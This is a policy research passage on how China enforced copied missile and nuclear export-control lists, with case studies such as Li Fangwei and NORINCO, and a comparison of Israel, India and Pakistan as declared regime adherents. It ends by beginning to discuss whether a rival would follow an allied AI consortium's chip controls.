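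China's additions do not breach the regimes' rules, since even members may control goods that are not on the lists. But they make list copying a poor measure of adherence. By that measure, China is closer to the regimes than it was in 2002, even though it now uses licences far more often to put pressure on other governments. A regime's guidelines are meant to make licensing offices keep weapons technology from dangerous buyers, but a state that copies only the list can use its licensing office against any target it chooses. In January 2026, for example, during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, China banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users.

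## How well China enforced the copied lists

China did much more to administer its copied lists than to punish companies that ignored them. By 2005 it had licensing procedures, training courses and a website for applicants, but had announced penalties against only two companies. China largely stopped selling complete ballistic missiles, but Chinese parts, materials and machinery kept reaching missile programmes in Iran, Pakistan and North Korea.

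The most detailed account of the early years is Medeiros's 2005 study for the RAND Corporation. Medeiros distinguishes implementation (turning policy into rules, licensing offices and instructions to companies) from enforcement (detecting, investigating and punishing breaches). He found that China had made far more progress on implementation, and called enforcement the weakest link in the system.

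The study relies on interviews with Chinese officials, analysts and businesspeople, conversations with Western diplomats, and the Chinese regulations. These sources are good evidence of the procedures but weaker evidence of the results, because officials were describing their own offices' work and China published no figures on the licences it granted or refused. Medeiros considered the evidence limited and mostly anecdotal.

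### The licensing office in 2004

The commerce ministry, which replaced the trade ministry in 2003, led the review of dual-use exports. One division with eight to ten staff did most of this work. Most were under 40, and some were recent graduates with little experience of export controls or interest in them. Victor Zaborsky, an export control researcher at the University of Georgia, counted seven staff in a 2005 article for SpaceNews. The equivalent bureau in the US Commerce Department had a few hundred staff.

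A small office may have been enough to process applications, since only 150 to 200 companies had permission to export sensitive goods. But 400,000 to 500,000 businesses had a general right to trade abroad, and any of them could try to ship a controlled item without applying. The division had little chance of finding the ones that did while it was also reviewing applications and training exporters.

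In 2004 the ministry also had no computerised database of past licences, refusals or foreign buyers. If officials refused an order and the buyer placed it again through another Chinese company, the second reviewer might not learn of the refusal. Late that year, officials said they were starting to build a database.

Customs officers had the separate problem of recognising controlled goods at the border. The government was assigning eight-digit codes to these goods so that officers could tell from a shipment's code whether it needed a licence. By the summer of 2004, about 35% of controlled items had a code (Medeiros gives 30% elsewhere in the study). For the rest, officers had to recognise items such as missile-grade gyroscopes by sight or trust the exporter's description. Some codes were also too broad, so foreign companies in China had to apply for licences for goods that were not on any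 control list.

Even a complete set of codes would not have stopped an exporter who declared the wrong one. Officers had to inspect the cargo to catch a wrong code, and equipment varied greatly between ports. Officers at Dandong, on the North Korean border, had no X-ray machines for vehicles and too little space for thorough manual checks.

China was working on some of these weaknesses. It held its first nationwide export control seminar in February 2003, kept a watch list of suspect Chinese companies, and had about 240 outside technical experts to consult. One large state-owned company told Medeiros it had begun auditing its export contracts.

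The commerce ministry's main job, however, was to promote trade. Its officials asked at international meetings how they could make money from administering export controls, which suggested to Medeiros that their division might have to raise some of its own funds. The Arms Control Association also identified a possible legal obstacle. Under a 2004 Chinese administrative law, suspicion alone that a buyer would divert goods was not enough to block an export, although officials using a catch-all clause often have little else to act on.

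### Tips from foreign governments

China found out about many illegal exports only when another government told it. According to Medeiros, the United States and Britain supplied such intelligence, and Israel may have too.

In the summer of 2003, US intelligence learned that a shipment of tributyl phosphate was about to leave China for North Korea. The chemical has industrial uses, but it can also be used to extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. The United States told China, which stopped the shipment. Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case public that November. China then set up a rapid-response team from the commerce and foreign ministries, customs, the police and COSTIND, the defence industry commission.

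China could therefore act quickly on a specific warning but might miss the same goods without one. Kan cites December 2002 press reports that a company in the port of Dalian had sold North Korea 20 tons of tributyl phosphate. In 2007 Singapore, working with US intelligence, intercepted a container that had already left China, carrying chemicals for solid missile fuel to an Iranian missile manufacturer.

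A government that depends on tips stops only the shipments that foreign intelligence services discover and choose to reveal. China was outside the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), so it did not receive the members' notices of refused exports. It also did little to generate its own leads. Medeiros found that investigators too readily accepted a company's account of its buyer.

After an investigation, the commerce ministry either penalised the company or, if it suspected a crime, referred the case to the police. On 25 May 2004 it announced its first penalties, against a trading company in Jiangsu province and a chemical producer in Shandong. Both had exported without permission goods covered by the 2002 missile regulations. The ministry fined them millions of renminbi (a million was then worth about $120,000) but withheld their names.

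These were still the only published penalties in April 2005. Officials told Medeiros that they had punished other companies privately and that the police were investigating two criminal cases, but Medeiros found no evidence of a conviction. The total number of penalties was therefore probably higher than two. But secret penalties do little to deter other exporters, who cannot learn from them which sales the government will punish.

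### NORINCO

Neither company appears to have been one of China's large state-owned arms groups. Some of those groups had the same official rank as a ministry, which made it hard for the commerce ministry to demand their export records or question their managers' judgement. Medeiros doubted that the ministry had enough political backing to investigate them.

NORINCO, the arms maker, was the most prominent example. The United States had penalised it repeatedly since the 1990s, and officials in the George W. Bush administration called it a "serial proliferator". On 19 September 2003 the State Department imposed further missile sanctions on the company. These sanctions also banned imports of other Chinese government products related to missiles, space systems, electronics and military aircraft, but the State Department had waived that ban six times by October 2006, according to the Congressional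 Research Service (2006). Washington was thus willing to punish the company but not to block the wider group of Chinese government imports.

In December 2004 the United States sanctioned NORINCO again, this time over sales to Iran. The company offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the sanctions, and Washington refused. The Arms Control Association saw the offer as an example of China bargaining over non-proliferation, because NORINCO could have just stopped the sales.

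The offer also suggests that NORINCO was more worried about American penalties than Chinese ones. The Chinese foreign ministry apparently was too. Its officials said they had advised companies against some exports that Chinese law allowed, because the United States might sanction the companies. The advice may have prevented some dangerous sales, but it gave companies no reason to fear Chinese penalties.

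### Li Fangwei

From the late 2000s, the best-known Chinese supplier of missile parts was Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, a private businessman who worked from Dalian through front companies. Iran Watch, a website of the US research group Wisconsin Project, described his business in testimony to a congressional commission in 2021. Li sold gyroscopes, accelerometers, high-strength alloys and graphite cylinders to the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, which runs Iran's solid-fuel missile programme.

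US prosecutors indicted Li twice in New York, the second time in 2014, for passing payments for these deals through American banks. The State Department sanctioned him twelve times between 2010 and May 2019. It concluded in 2019 that his supplies had helped Iran improve the range, accuracy and lethality of its missiles.

Throughout this period Li remained in China, where American prosecutors could not reach him. A 2018 study cited by Iran Watch suggested that he was still trading from Dalian with help from relatives. Iran Watch found no sign that the Chinese government had pressed him to stop.

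China took no action against another businessman, Sihai Cheng, or his partners. Between 2005 and 2012, Cheng supplied thousands of parts, including hundreds of American pressure gauges for centrifuges, to a company in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. After his arrest in London in 2014, Britain extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to nine years in prison. Chinese officials reportedly objected to American prosecutions of Chinese citizens.

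The Chinese authorities could not plausibly deny having heard of Li. By the end of 2014 his sales to Iran were so notorious that a US congressional committee asked for an intelligence report on China's support for them. The authorities had grounds to investigate whether or not the goods he shipped were on China's list. Listed goods needed export licences, and the catch-all clause covered unlisted goods that he knew were for Iranian missiles of the class on the list.

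### The launcher vehicles

On 15 April 2012 North Korea paraded what appeared to be a new intercontinental missile on a 16-wheel launcher. A company in CASIC, a Chinese state-owned missile group, had built the vehicle, a 122-ton off-road model called the WS51200.

Kan reports that Wuhan Sanjiang, an exporter in the same group, shipped four of these vehicles from Shanghai in August 2011 and described them on a shipping document as "off-road trucks". Iran Watch puts the total at six and says they were sold as timber transporters. UN and US investigations concluded that North Korea had illegally converted them into missile launchers.

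The Chinese foreign ministry said that China had complied with UN resolutions and its own export controls. The Obama administration raised the case privately but imposed no sanctions. An unnamed White House official called China's conduct "poor performance" in carrying out UN sanctions rather than "willful proliferation", because the vehicles had apparently left China without launching equipment and North Korea could have bought them for civilian use.

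That defence is weak because catch-all clauses exist for sales like this one, even if a heavy off-road truck does not appear on a control list. The buyer was in a country under UN missile sanctions. The manufacturer belonged to a group that made missiles, so it was better placed than most Chinese companies to know that the truck could carry them.

The UN later recommended that countries refuse to sell such vehicles to North Korea. China disregarded this at least once, when three-axle trucks from another state-owned manufacturer reached North Korea, which used them to carry guided artillery rockets.

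Wuhan Sanjiang also stayed in business. According to Iran Watch, it shipped defence goods to the developer of Pakistan's solid-fuel missiles in 2014, and in 2017 it sent parts that can be used in missile launchers to another Pakistani entity linked to nuclear and missile work. Also in 2017, the US Treasury sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang for selling more than $1 million worth of navigation equipment and sensors to an Iranian maker of military electronics. The State Department sanctioned it again in February 2020 for supporting Iran's missile programme.

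### American sanctions since 2023

More recent American cases have involved machinery and materials for making missiles. In October 2023 the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan's ballistic missile programme with items including machinery for producing solid-fuel rocket motors. In April 2024 it sanctioned three more Chinese companies and a Belarusian maker of vehicle chassis. That September it sanctioned a Beijing research institute that it said had helped Pakistan obtain equipment for testing large rocket motors.

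Chemical sales to Iran became a major concern. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a network of companies and people in Iran and China over purchases of propellant ingredients, including sodium perchlorate, which manufacturers can convert into ammonium perchlorate, the main oxidiser in solid rocket fuel. If a control list names only ammonium perchlorate, officials must use a catch-all clause to stop sales of sodium perchlorate.

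Chinese spokespeople responded to the sanctions over Pakistan by saying China opposes unilateral measures that have no basis in international law or authorisation from the UN Security Council. China had responded similarly for years. In 2004 the foreign ministry called US sanctions "wrong practices", and in 2011 China told Washington that it enforced only the UN's sanctions on Iran.

This argument is about whether the United States has the right to punish Chinese companies, and it leaves open whether those companies had the licences that Chinese law required. Either Chinese officials approved the exports or the companies broke Chinese law, whatever the status of the American sanctions.

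### The MTCR application

Because the MTCR's members judge a candidate's enforcement as well as its laws, China's application depended on its weakest area.

Relations began well. The regime's Polish chair, Mariusz Handzlik, had invited China to take part in 2002–03, and the two sides first met in Paris in early 2004. China Daily (2004) puts the meeting in January, while Kerr and Boese, in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*, date the start of the talks to 10 February. After a second round in Beijing that June, a Chinese spokesman said the regime's chair had promised "positive consideration" of China's application (Rediff, *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation*, 2004). China applied in July.

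In the weeks before the members' annual meeting, the United States sanctioned eight Chinese companies. It accused one of them, Xinshidai, of spreading missile technology. The members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October and did not admit China. A US official explained in the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* that China was "not there yet" and that members were concerned about whether it would live up to the regime's standards.

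Accounts differ on whether the members discussed the application in Seoul. Zaborsky wrote that they began discussing it there and put off a decision, but a newsletter from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported in a headline that they had not discussed it. At their next meeting, in Madrid in September 2005, they chose not to take it up.

The regime decides by consensus, so one objection was enough to keep China out. According to Huang, several members blocked it, most notably the United States. American and British officials told the Arms Control Association that Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge China's progress. Even so, the other members agreed that China needed to do much more to stop sensitive exports. Ten other candidates, including Romania and Kazakhstan, also failed to get in that year.

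American officials had a second concern, which might have led them to veto China's membership even if its enforcement had been perfect. Members can trade rocket technology more easily with one another, and Zaborsky reported fears in Washington that China would use technology for its space rockets to improve the missiles it aimed at the United States. In June 2005 China successfully tested the JL-2, a submarine-launched missile that could reach parts of American territory from waters near the Chinese coast.

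Zaborsky nevertheless favoured admitting China. In the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, he argued that leaving China out would only encourage it to keep selling missile technology to countries of concern. He later pointed out that China had cooperated well during its first sixteen months in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. That example became less persuasive once China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan.

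Huang found the talks stalled in 2012. Chinese officials were frustrated that other countries had not returned what the officials saw as a gesture of goodwill. An undated NTI profile says that the MTCR application "remains under review", but it has made no progress in 22 years, and China's own interest has declined. The lack of progress weakened one incentive for better enforcement, because China had little reason left to expect membership in return.

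### What changed and how to measure it

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Chinese state companies sold complete missiles to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* (2021) concludes from official US reports that the Chinese government has apparently since ended its direct involvement in transfers of complete missile systems.

There may be exceptions. Saudi Arabia reportedly received DF-21 missiles from China in 2007, though China has not confirmed this. Satellite images from 2019 suggest that Saudi Arabia also built a factory for solid-fuel missile engines, possibly with Chinese help. Iran Watch points out that neither the sale nor the help could have happened without the Chinese state. Chinese state companies have also sold armed drones that meet or nearly meet the MTCR's threshold for its most sensitive items.

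The decline in missile sales is good evidence that China's policy changed, but weak evidence that its enforcement improved. Only a few state companies make ballistic missiles, so the government can end these sales by telling those companies to stop, without a licensing database or a well-trained customs service. Demand had also shifted from whole missiles to parts and machine tools as Pakistan and Iran built their own missiles. Woodrow, the former US defence intelligence analyst, argued in *Beijing's Missile Controls* that North Korea had taken over much of China's missile business.

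Controls on parts are harder to enforce, because thousands of private companies can make or trade the parts. US intelligence reported in 2011 that the Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme were mainly private companies and individuals. In its annual compliance reports, the State Department found that Chinese suppliers were still providing MTCR-controlled goods to missile programmes of concern in 2018 and 2020. It had asked China to investigate a number of these cases, and most remained unresolved.

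The number of American sanctions on Chinese companies is a rough measure of China's record. Zaborsky calculated that the State Department imposed 115 sanctions on foreign companies for irresponsible exports between January 2001 and April 2005, and that 80 of them, about 70%, were against Chinese companies. The Obama administration sanctioned Chinese suppliers 18 times between 2009 and the start of 2015.

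But these numbers reflect American decisions as well as Chinese exports. They rise when Congress passes a new sanctions law, when intelligence agencies look harder or when an administration wants to be stricter. One seller can also account for many sanctions, as Li did. Some serious cases are missing from the count, including the launcher vehicles that reached North Korea in 2011. An American sanction also doesn't prove a breach of Chinese law, since the two countries control different goods and have different standards of proof.

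The Arms Control Association found in 2005 that China did not publish the number of license applications, approvals, refusals, prosecutions or uses of the catch-all clause. Without these figures, outsiders could not tell whether Chinese officials were refusing many dangerous sales or almost none.

Even full licensing figures would be an incomplete measure of enforcement. A low refusal rate could mean that officials approved too much, or that companies had learned not to apply for sales that officials would reject. The figures would also omit smugglers, who do not apply for licences. Individual cases are more informative because they show what China did once it knew about a particular seller, but most known cases are ones that American investigators chose to pursue and publicise.

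### Weak capacity, lack of will or deliberate policy

China's poor enforcement has three main explanations. China may have lacked the means to stop illegal exports, had the means but not cared enough to use them, or wanted some of the exports to go ahead.

| Explanation | Likely offenders | Response to a reliable tip | Effect of more staff and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak capacity | Mostly small, obscure firms | China acts on it | Illegal exports fall |
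| Lack of will | Any firm China has no urgent reason to stop | China acts when its own interests are at stake | Little change |
| Deliberate policy | Suppliers of China's partners, often state-owned | China ignores it or protects the seller | No change for favoured buyers |

Weak capacity is a good explanation for China's poor enforcement in the early 2000s. A handful of officials without a database could not supervise hundreds of thousands of traders, and customs officers often lacked the training or equipment to recognise what they were inspecting. China was also new to enforcing export controls. Huang notes that enforcement usually lags behind declared policy in other countries too.

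It is a poor explanation for Li's long career. The hard part of enforcement is usually finding the seller, and the United States had published Li's name, city and customers. China's rare-earth licences have since shown how closely it can supervise exports that matter to it. The comparison is imperfect because rare earths come from far fewer suppliers than machine parts do. Still, China could surely have investigated one well-known trader in Dalian.

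A government's capacity to enforce export controls depends partly on political will, because the government decides how many inspectors to hire. Medeiros could not determine whether China's investigations were weak because it lacked resources, political will or both, but thought the shortage of money and trained staff itself suggested that China's leaders did not take enforcement seriously enough.

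Lack of will explains the difference between Li's case and the tributyl phosphate seizure. In 2003 North Korea's nuclear programme threatened a crisis on China's border, and China was hosting talks to contain it, so it acted when warned about a chemical used to make plutonium. In July 2009, two months after North Korea's second nuclear test, Chinese customs officers confiscated a smuggled shipment of vanadium, a metal used in strong steel. Iranian missiles posed no comparable threat to China. In 2010 William Burns, a senior US diplomat, told Congress that China had acted on American information about companies dealing with Iran "in some cases", but that its record was mixed.

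China might have punished more sellers in secret, as it did before 2005. If it punished Li, the penalty did not work, because the State Department was still reporting on his supplies to Iran in 2019. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not devoted the effort or resources needed to stop such exports. He argued that when this lack of effort continues for 20 years despite criticism, "over time it becomes a choice".

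Woodrow went further and argued in 2002 that China had always made such sales mainly for political reasons. He called it "nonsense" to think that Chinese firms could export missile and nuclear technology on a large scale without their leaders' consent. Zaborsky thought it possible that the leadership had weighed the consequences and decided to support Iran and Pakistan even if that brought American sanctions.

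Some exports do not fit that view. Brokers used front companies and false descriptions to hide shipments, sometimes to deceive American suppliers and sometimes to evade controls in China. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency testified in 2004 that Chinese entities were involved in Pakistani and Iranian weapons programmes "in some cases" without their government's knowledge. A senior Pakistani diplomat recalled that in 2002 Chinese officials complained that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist, was in China bribing people, and asked for his removal. Their complaint suggests that the Chinese government was not deliberately supplying everything Khan wanted.

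Weak capacity probably explains many of the violations before 2005, and lack of will better explains later ones. Deliberate policy is most plausible in the case of Pakistan, because China had a strategic interest in supporting its missile programme as a counterweight to India. Wuhan Sanjiang's shipments in 2014 and 2017 came from a state-owned missile group and went to organisations linked to Pakistan's missile work. No licence or penalty for them has come to light, so it is unclear whether Chinese officials approved the sales or never looked at them.

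## Israel, India and Pakistan as declared adherents

Israel, India and Pakistan are outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and all three are known or believed to have nuclear weapons. Like China, each promised to follow the rules of a regime it did not belong to, but they benefited very unequally. Israel escaped American sanctions. India gained nuclear trade and membership of three regimes. Pakistan got almost nothing, although by 2016 it, like India, had matched its control lists to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

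### Israel

In September 1991 the United States confronted Israel over exports of ballistic missile components to South Africa. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Sanctions Waived Against Israel After It Sold Arms to Pretoria*, President George H. W. Bush waived sanctions set out in a 1990 US law once Israel promised to follow the MTCR. A pro-Israel lobbyist told the agency that the pledge "wipes away any past transgressions".

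On 15 October the United States did impose two years of trade sanctions on Armscor, the South African arms company that had bought the components. The sales may have included more than components, since the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (1993) wrote that Israeli officials had admitted exporting Jericho I missiles.

China made its first public MTCR promise only weeks later, but to end sanctions that Washington had already imposed. Israel avoided sanctions altogether.

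Israel made its commitment to the United States rather than to the MTCR, which is probably why it is not among the regime's four formal adherents. The bilateral commitment did, however, meet the definition of an adherent in US law.

On 13 August 2004 Israel became the first of the six countries that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) lists as adherents to its guidelines. Adhering did not exempt Israel from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, so NSG members still could not sell it a power reactor.

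Israel's main export law, the Defense Export Control Law of 2007, replaced a set of older orders sixteen years after the missile pledge. MTCR delegations visited Israel in 2018 and 2020, and NTI records that the second one met the country's Defense Export Controls Agency. The delegations came for discussions rather than inspections, so their visits provide little evidence of how well Israel enforces its rules.

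### India's change of mind

India was a target of the regimes for two decades before it began to copy them. Its 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the NSG. The MTCR's rules did not distinguish between military missiles and civilian space rockets, so they cut off much of the foreign help for India's space agency. In *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*, Sood (2018) recalls that India regarded the regimes as a form of neo-colonialism. Sood, a retired ambassador who ran the Indian foreign ministry's disarmament division for eight years, is well informed but has an interest in presenting India's record favourably.

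The change came partly because Indian manufacturers' dual-use chemicals had, embarrassingly, been reaching Iran and Iraq, where chemical weapons were in use. India issued its first list, of chemicals, in 1993 and added nuclear and other materials in 1995. In 2000 it combined these controls into an eight-category list known as SCOMET, which made it easier to match the regimes' lists later.

India soon gained small benefits from stricter controls. In January 2004, India and the United States launched a programme under which India tightened its export rules and accepted American end-use inspections. The United States lifted restrictions on some Indian nuclear safety and space bodies and, according to Sood, refused far fewer licences.

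In June 2005 India passed a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It included a catch-all clause and covered brokers, goods in transit and technology sent by intangible means, such as email. Six weeks later Prime Minister Manmohan Singh reached a much larger agreement with President George W. Bush.

### The 2005 agreement and the 2008 waiver

The White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005) set out the exchange. Bush undertook to seek changes to American law and to "adjust international regimes" so that India could buy civilian nuclear technology and fuel. India promised to:

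- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under international inspection;
- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and information;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it;
- pass comprehensive export control laws and adhere to the MTCR and NSG guidelines.

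Export controls were thus one part of a wider bargain, and the quickest to deliver. That same July, India matched its national list to the NSG's and added many items from the MTCR's annex. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not approve the inspection agreement until August 2008.

The NSG then had to agree by consensus to exempt India from the full-scope safeguards requirement. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted more conditions. On 5 September 2008 India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated India's nuclear test moratorium and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A European diplomat told the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) that this statement was the turning point, although Ireland and several others did not accept it as a substitute for binding conditions.

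Political pressure also helped secure the waiver. Sood describes calls at the highest level, including one from Bush to the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, who had declined to take Singh's call. China did not want to be the only country blocking the decision, and its delegation stayed away from the final session. The group approved the waiver early on 6 September.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) allows members to sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use in its inspected civilian facilities, even though its military facilities remain closed to inspectors. Members must notify one another of the reactor and fuel-cycle exports they approve, and the group's usual restraint on enrichment and reprocessing technology still applies.

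Under the waiver, the group's chair also had to consult India about changes to the guidelines. India could therefore comment on proposed amendments, though it still had no vote. Most adherents hear about a change only after members have agreed to it.

India received all this before the NSG recorded it as an adherent. Two days after the 2008 waiver, its foreign ministry wrote to the IAEA that India complied with the guidelines, but the group dates India's adherence from a second notice, on 9 May 2016. The IAEA's *Communication reçue de la mission permanente de l’Inde* (2016) reproduces both documents. India earned the waiver with the commitments in its agreement with the United States, not with the formal declaration, which came later.

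### Three regimes and one refusal

In November 2010 President Barack Obama announced that the United States would support India's membership of all four regimes. It would also encourage "the evolution of regime membership criteria", which suggests that US officials expected the existing criteria to be a problem.

The United States changed its own rules first. A regulation in the Federal Register (2011) removed nine Indian organisations, including India's main missile manufacturer and four parts of its space agency, from the Entity List, which names foreign bodies subject to extra licence requirements. The regulation also took India out of three groups of countries that raised nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile concerns, and put it in the MTCR members' group "as an adherent".

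Some of this was symbolic. Exporters still needed a licence to send India goods on the missile control list, as they did for every country except Canada. But they no longer needed a licence for an unlisted item merely because it would go into an Indian rocket or drone, unless they knew the rocket or drone would deliver weapons of mass destruction.

India applied to join the MTCR in June 2015. That October Italy vetoed the application, although most members strongly supported it. Italy objected because India was prosecuting two Italian marines who had shot dead two Indian fishermen in 2012. The two governments settled the dispute, and India joined on 27 June 2016. It entered the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018.

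Membership brought India fewer direct benefits than the 2008 waiver had. As Sood points out, the MTCR's guidelines treat exports to members and non-members the same way. Joining mainly reassured other governments about India's controls, which could make their licensing offices more willing to approve a sale.

In August 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2018), the US Commerce Department's export control office, moved India into a still more favoured group. According to Udayavani's *India third Asian nation to get STA-1 status from US* (2018), this status had traditionally gone only to members of all four regimes, so the United States made an exception for India.

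The missing regime was the NSG, which India applied to join in May 2016. Sood dates the application to one day after India's notice to the IAEA, while IDSA (2016), an Indian defence institute, dates it to three days after. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported that the members met in Seoul that June and decided only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT.

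When the NSG considers an applicant, one factor is whether it belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. India cannot satisfy this factor without giving up its nuclear weapons, because the NPT recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear powers. China argued that the group should agree on a formula for all states in India's position before considering individual applicants. Sood thinks China's real concern was its own status as Asia's only recognised nuclear power.

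Sood also argues that the NPT factor has never been a strict requirement, because France helped found the group in 1975 and joined the treaty only in 1992. The precedent is weak because France had tested before 1967 and could join the treaty as a nuclear power whenever it chose. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey had reservations, as did China. India was still collecting promises of support in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach", according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

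### Pakistan

Pakistan began building its controls after one of the worst known failures of nuclear export control, in which A. Q. Khan's network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. In 2004 Pakistan passed an export control law covering goods and technology related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems.

The law covers re-exports, goods in transit and intangible transfers, includes a catch-all clause and makes violations a crime. Pakistan issued its first control lists in 2005, created a licensing division in its foreign ministry in 2007 and added detailed licensing and enforcement rules in 2009. Pakistan described this history in its notice of adherence to the NSG guidelines, dated 18 May 2016 and published in the IAEA's *Communication reçue de la mission permanente du Pakistan* (2016).

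Pakistan gave its notice nine days after India's and applied for membership the next day. Sartaj Aziz, the prime minister's foreign policy adviser, said, "Our strategy was to apply after India did," and added that the application had been ready for three months. Dawn's *Pakistan tells US it holds 'credentials' to join nuclear suppliers club* (2016) reports that Pakistan's foreign secretary pressed the country's case with an American envoy the day before the notice.

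Pakistan wanted the NSG to hold it and India to the same standard. *Pakistan applies for the membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2016) calls for "non-discriminatory" criteria for countries that have never joined the NPT. Naqvi's *The Case for Pakistan* bases the country's claim partly on its need for nuclear power.

The NSG neither admitted Pakistan nor gave it a waiver like India's. MTCR delegations briefed Pakistani officials in 2017 and 2018, but the regime also offers briefings to countries that have not declared adherence. China's reactor sales to Pakistan began long before Pakistan declared adherence, so they were not a reward for it. India's 2008 waiver may have helped Pakistan more than Pakistan's own declaration did. Sood argues that the waiver emboldened China to announce further reactors for Pakistan.

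Pakistan has nevertheless kept its lists up to date. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan notifies revised control lists under the Export Control Act 2004* (2026) announced the most recent revision, made in October 2025 to keep the lists matched with those of the NSG, the MTCR and the Australia Group. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pakistan Export Control Information* page describes Pakistan's lists as consistent with those of every regime except Wassenaar. Pakistan may be hoping for membership later, but the UN's Resolution 1540 also requires it to have effective controls, and it needed to repair its reputation after the Khan affair.

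### Motives and rewards compared

| Country | Main commitments | What it wanted most | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | MTCR pledge to the US, 1991; NSG adherence, 2004 | To avoid sanctions | A sanctions waiver |
| India | MTCR and NSG pledge to the US, 2005; NSG notice, 2016 | Nuclear trade and recognition, later membership | The NSG waiver, easier US licensing, membership of three regimes |
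| Pakistan | NSG adherence, 2016 | Equal treatment with India, nuclear trade | Briefings |
| China | Missile promises to the US, 1991–2000; nuclear lists, 1997–98 | Sanctions relief, satellite launches, US nuclear technology | Sanctions relief, some launches, nuclear cooperation, NSG membership |

The large rewards all followed negotiations with the United States. Israel and Pakistan made their NSG declarations unilaterally, and neither gained much from doing so, as one would expect from the NSG's rules. A government that wanted something specific had to negotiate with a state that could provide it.

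Recognition is harder to separate from the other motives. India wanted other governments to accept it as a responsible nuclear power, and the 2005 statement used almost those words. But that recognition was also the argument for letting India buy reactors. For Pakistan, being left out of the NSG while India joined would have been a loss even if Pakistan never bought a reactor from a member.

### Friendship or good controls?

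A cynical explanation is that the United States and its allies rewarded their friends, regardless of how good those friends' export controls were. The Israeli case supports this explanation. After the sanctions waiver, the US Commerce Department issued a list warning exporters about foreign missile projects. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Missiles too Dangerous to Name*, the list included South Africa's part of the Jericho project but left out Israel's.

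India and Pakistan adopted similar lists with very different results, which supports the same conclusion. In its 2018 regulation (Federal Register, 2018), the American government attributes India's entry into three regimes to "the effective support of the United States". It justifies India's new status partly by its position as a Major Defense Partner, which has nothing to do with the quality of its licensing. Even Sood, who stresses India's good record, describes the nuclear agreement as an effort to change the relationship between India and the United States.

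Yet friendship with the United States did not reliably bring rewards. In December 2002 Washington still counted Israel among its countries of missile concern, eleven years after Israel's MTCR pledge. Israel may not have minded much, since it bought American weapons by other routes and, in Sood's view, had its own reasons for staying out of the NSG. Pakistan is a clearer counterexample. Washington named it a major non-NATO ally in 2004, a year before the agreement with India, but offered it no comparable nuclear deal.

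India's and Pakistan's records also differed more than their control lists did. India had separated its civilian and military facilities and accepted inspections and an Additional Protocol for the civilian ones. Pakistan had inspections at particular reactors but had taken none of these wider steps. India's known lapses were mostly chemical exports from before it had controls, whereas Khan had sold centrifuge technology to three governments. A suspicious NSG member with no interest in pleasing Washington still had good reasons to treat the two applicants differently.

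American support was also not enough to prevent Italy's veto in 2015 or to get India into the NSG in Seoul in 2016. These refusals are poor evidence that the regimes reward good controls, because Italy was quarrelling over a criminal case and India's export controls were not the main obstacle to joining the NSG. The refusals do suggest that a candidate needs tolerable relations with every member, including any with an unrelated grievance.

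On balance, India's relations with the United States explain the size of its reward better than its export controls do, but India probably could not have obtained the waiver without those controls. The six reluctant governments had asked for non-proliferation commitments, and American officials needed a record they could defend. Pakistan had adopted the control lists, but it had neither such a record nor a sponsor with enough influence over the other members.

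China differed from Israel and India mainly in how much it would have to give up by restricting its exports. Israel was already phasing out its military contracts with South Africa when it made its MTCR pledge. India had no important foreign customer for missiles or enrichment plants, so it gave up little by promising not to supply them. China was arming Pakistan to balance India, and the American bargain it turned down in 1998 would have required it to stop doing so. The NSG asked less of China before admitting it. According to Sood, the members let China in even though it had promised to follow the group's guidelines only "once admitted".

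## Whether a rival would follow an AI consortium's chip controls

The member states of an allied AI consortium, which is still hypothetical, would build advanced AI together and set common controls on chips and models. China, the most likely rival, could follow only some of the chip controls. It could license its own sales of AI chips to third countries and regulate large data centres at home. But today's chip controls exist mainly to keep advanced chips out of China, and China, as the buyer, cannot copy that part.

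### What the proposals say about non-members

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with other states, and stopping non-members from undercutting these efforts. This arrangement is looser than a joint project because private companies would still build the AI, but it would need the same controls on outsiders. Members would coordinate export controls on chips, chip-making equipment and large amounts of cloud computing. Non-members could obtain high-risk AI only on conditions the members set together.

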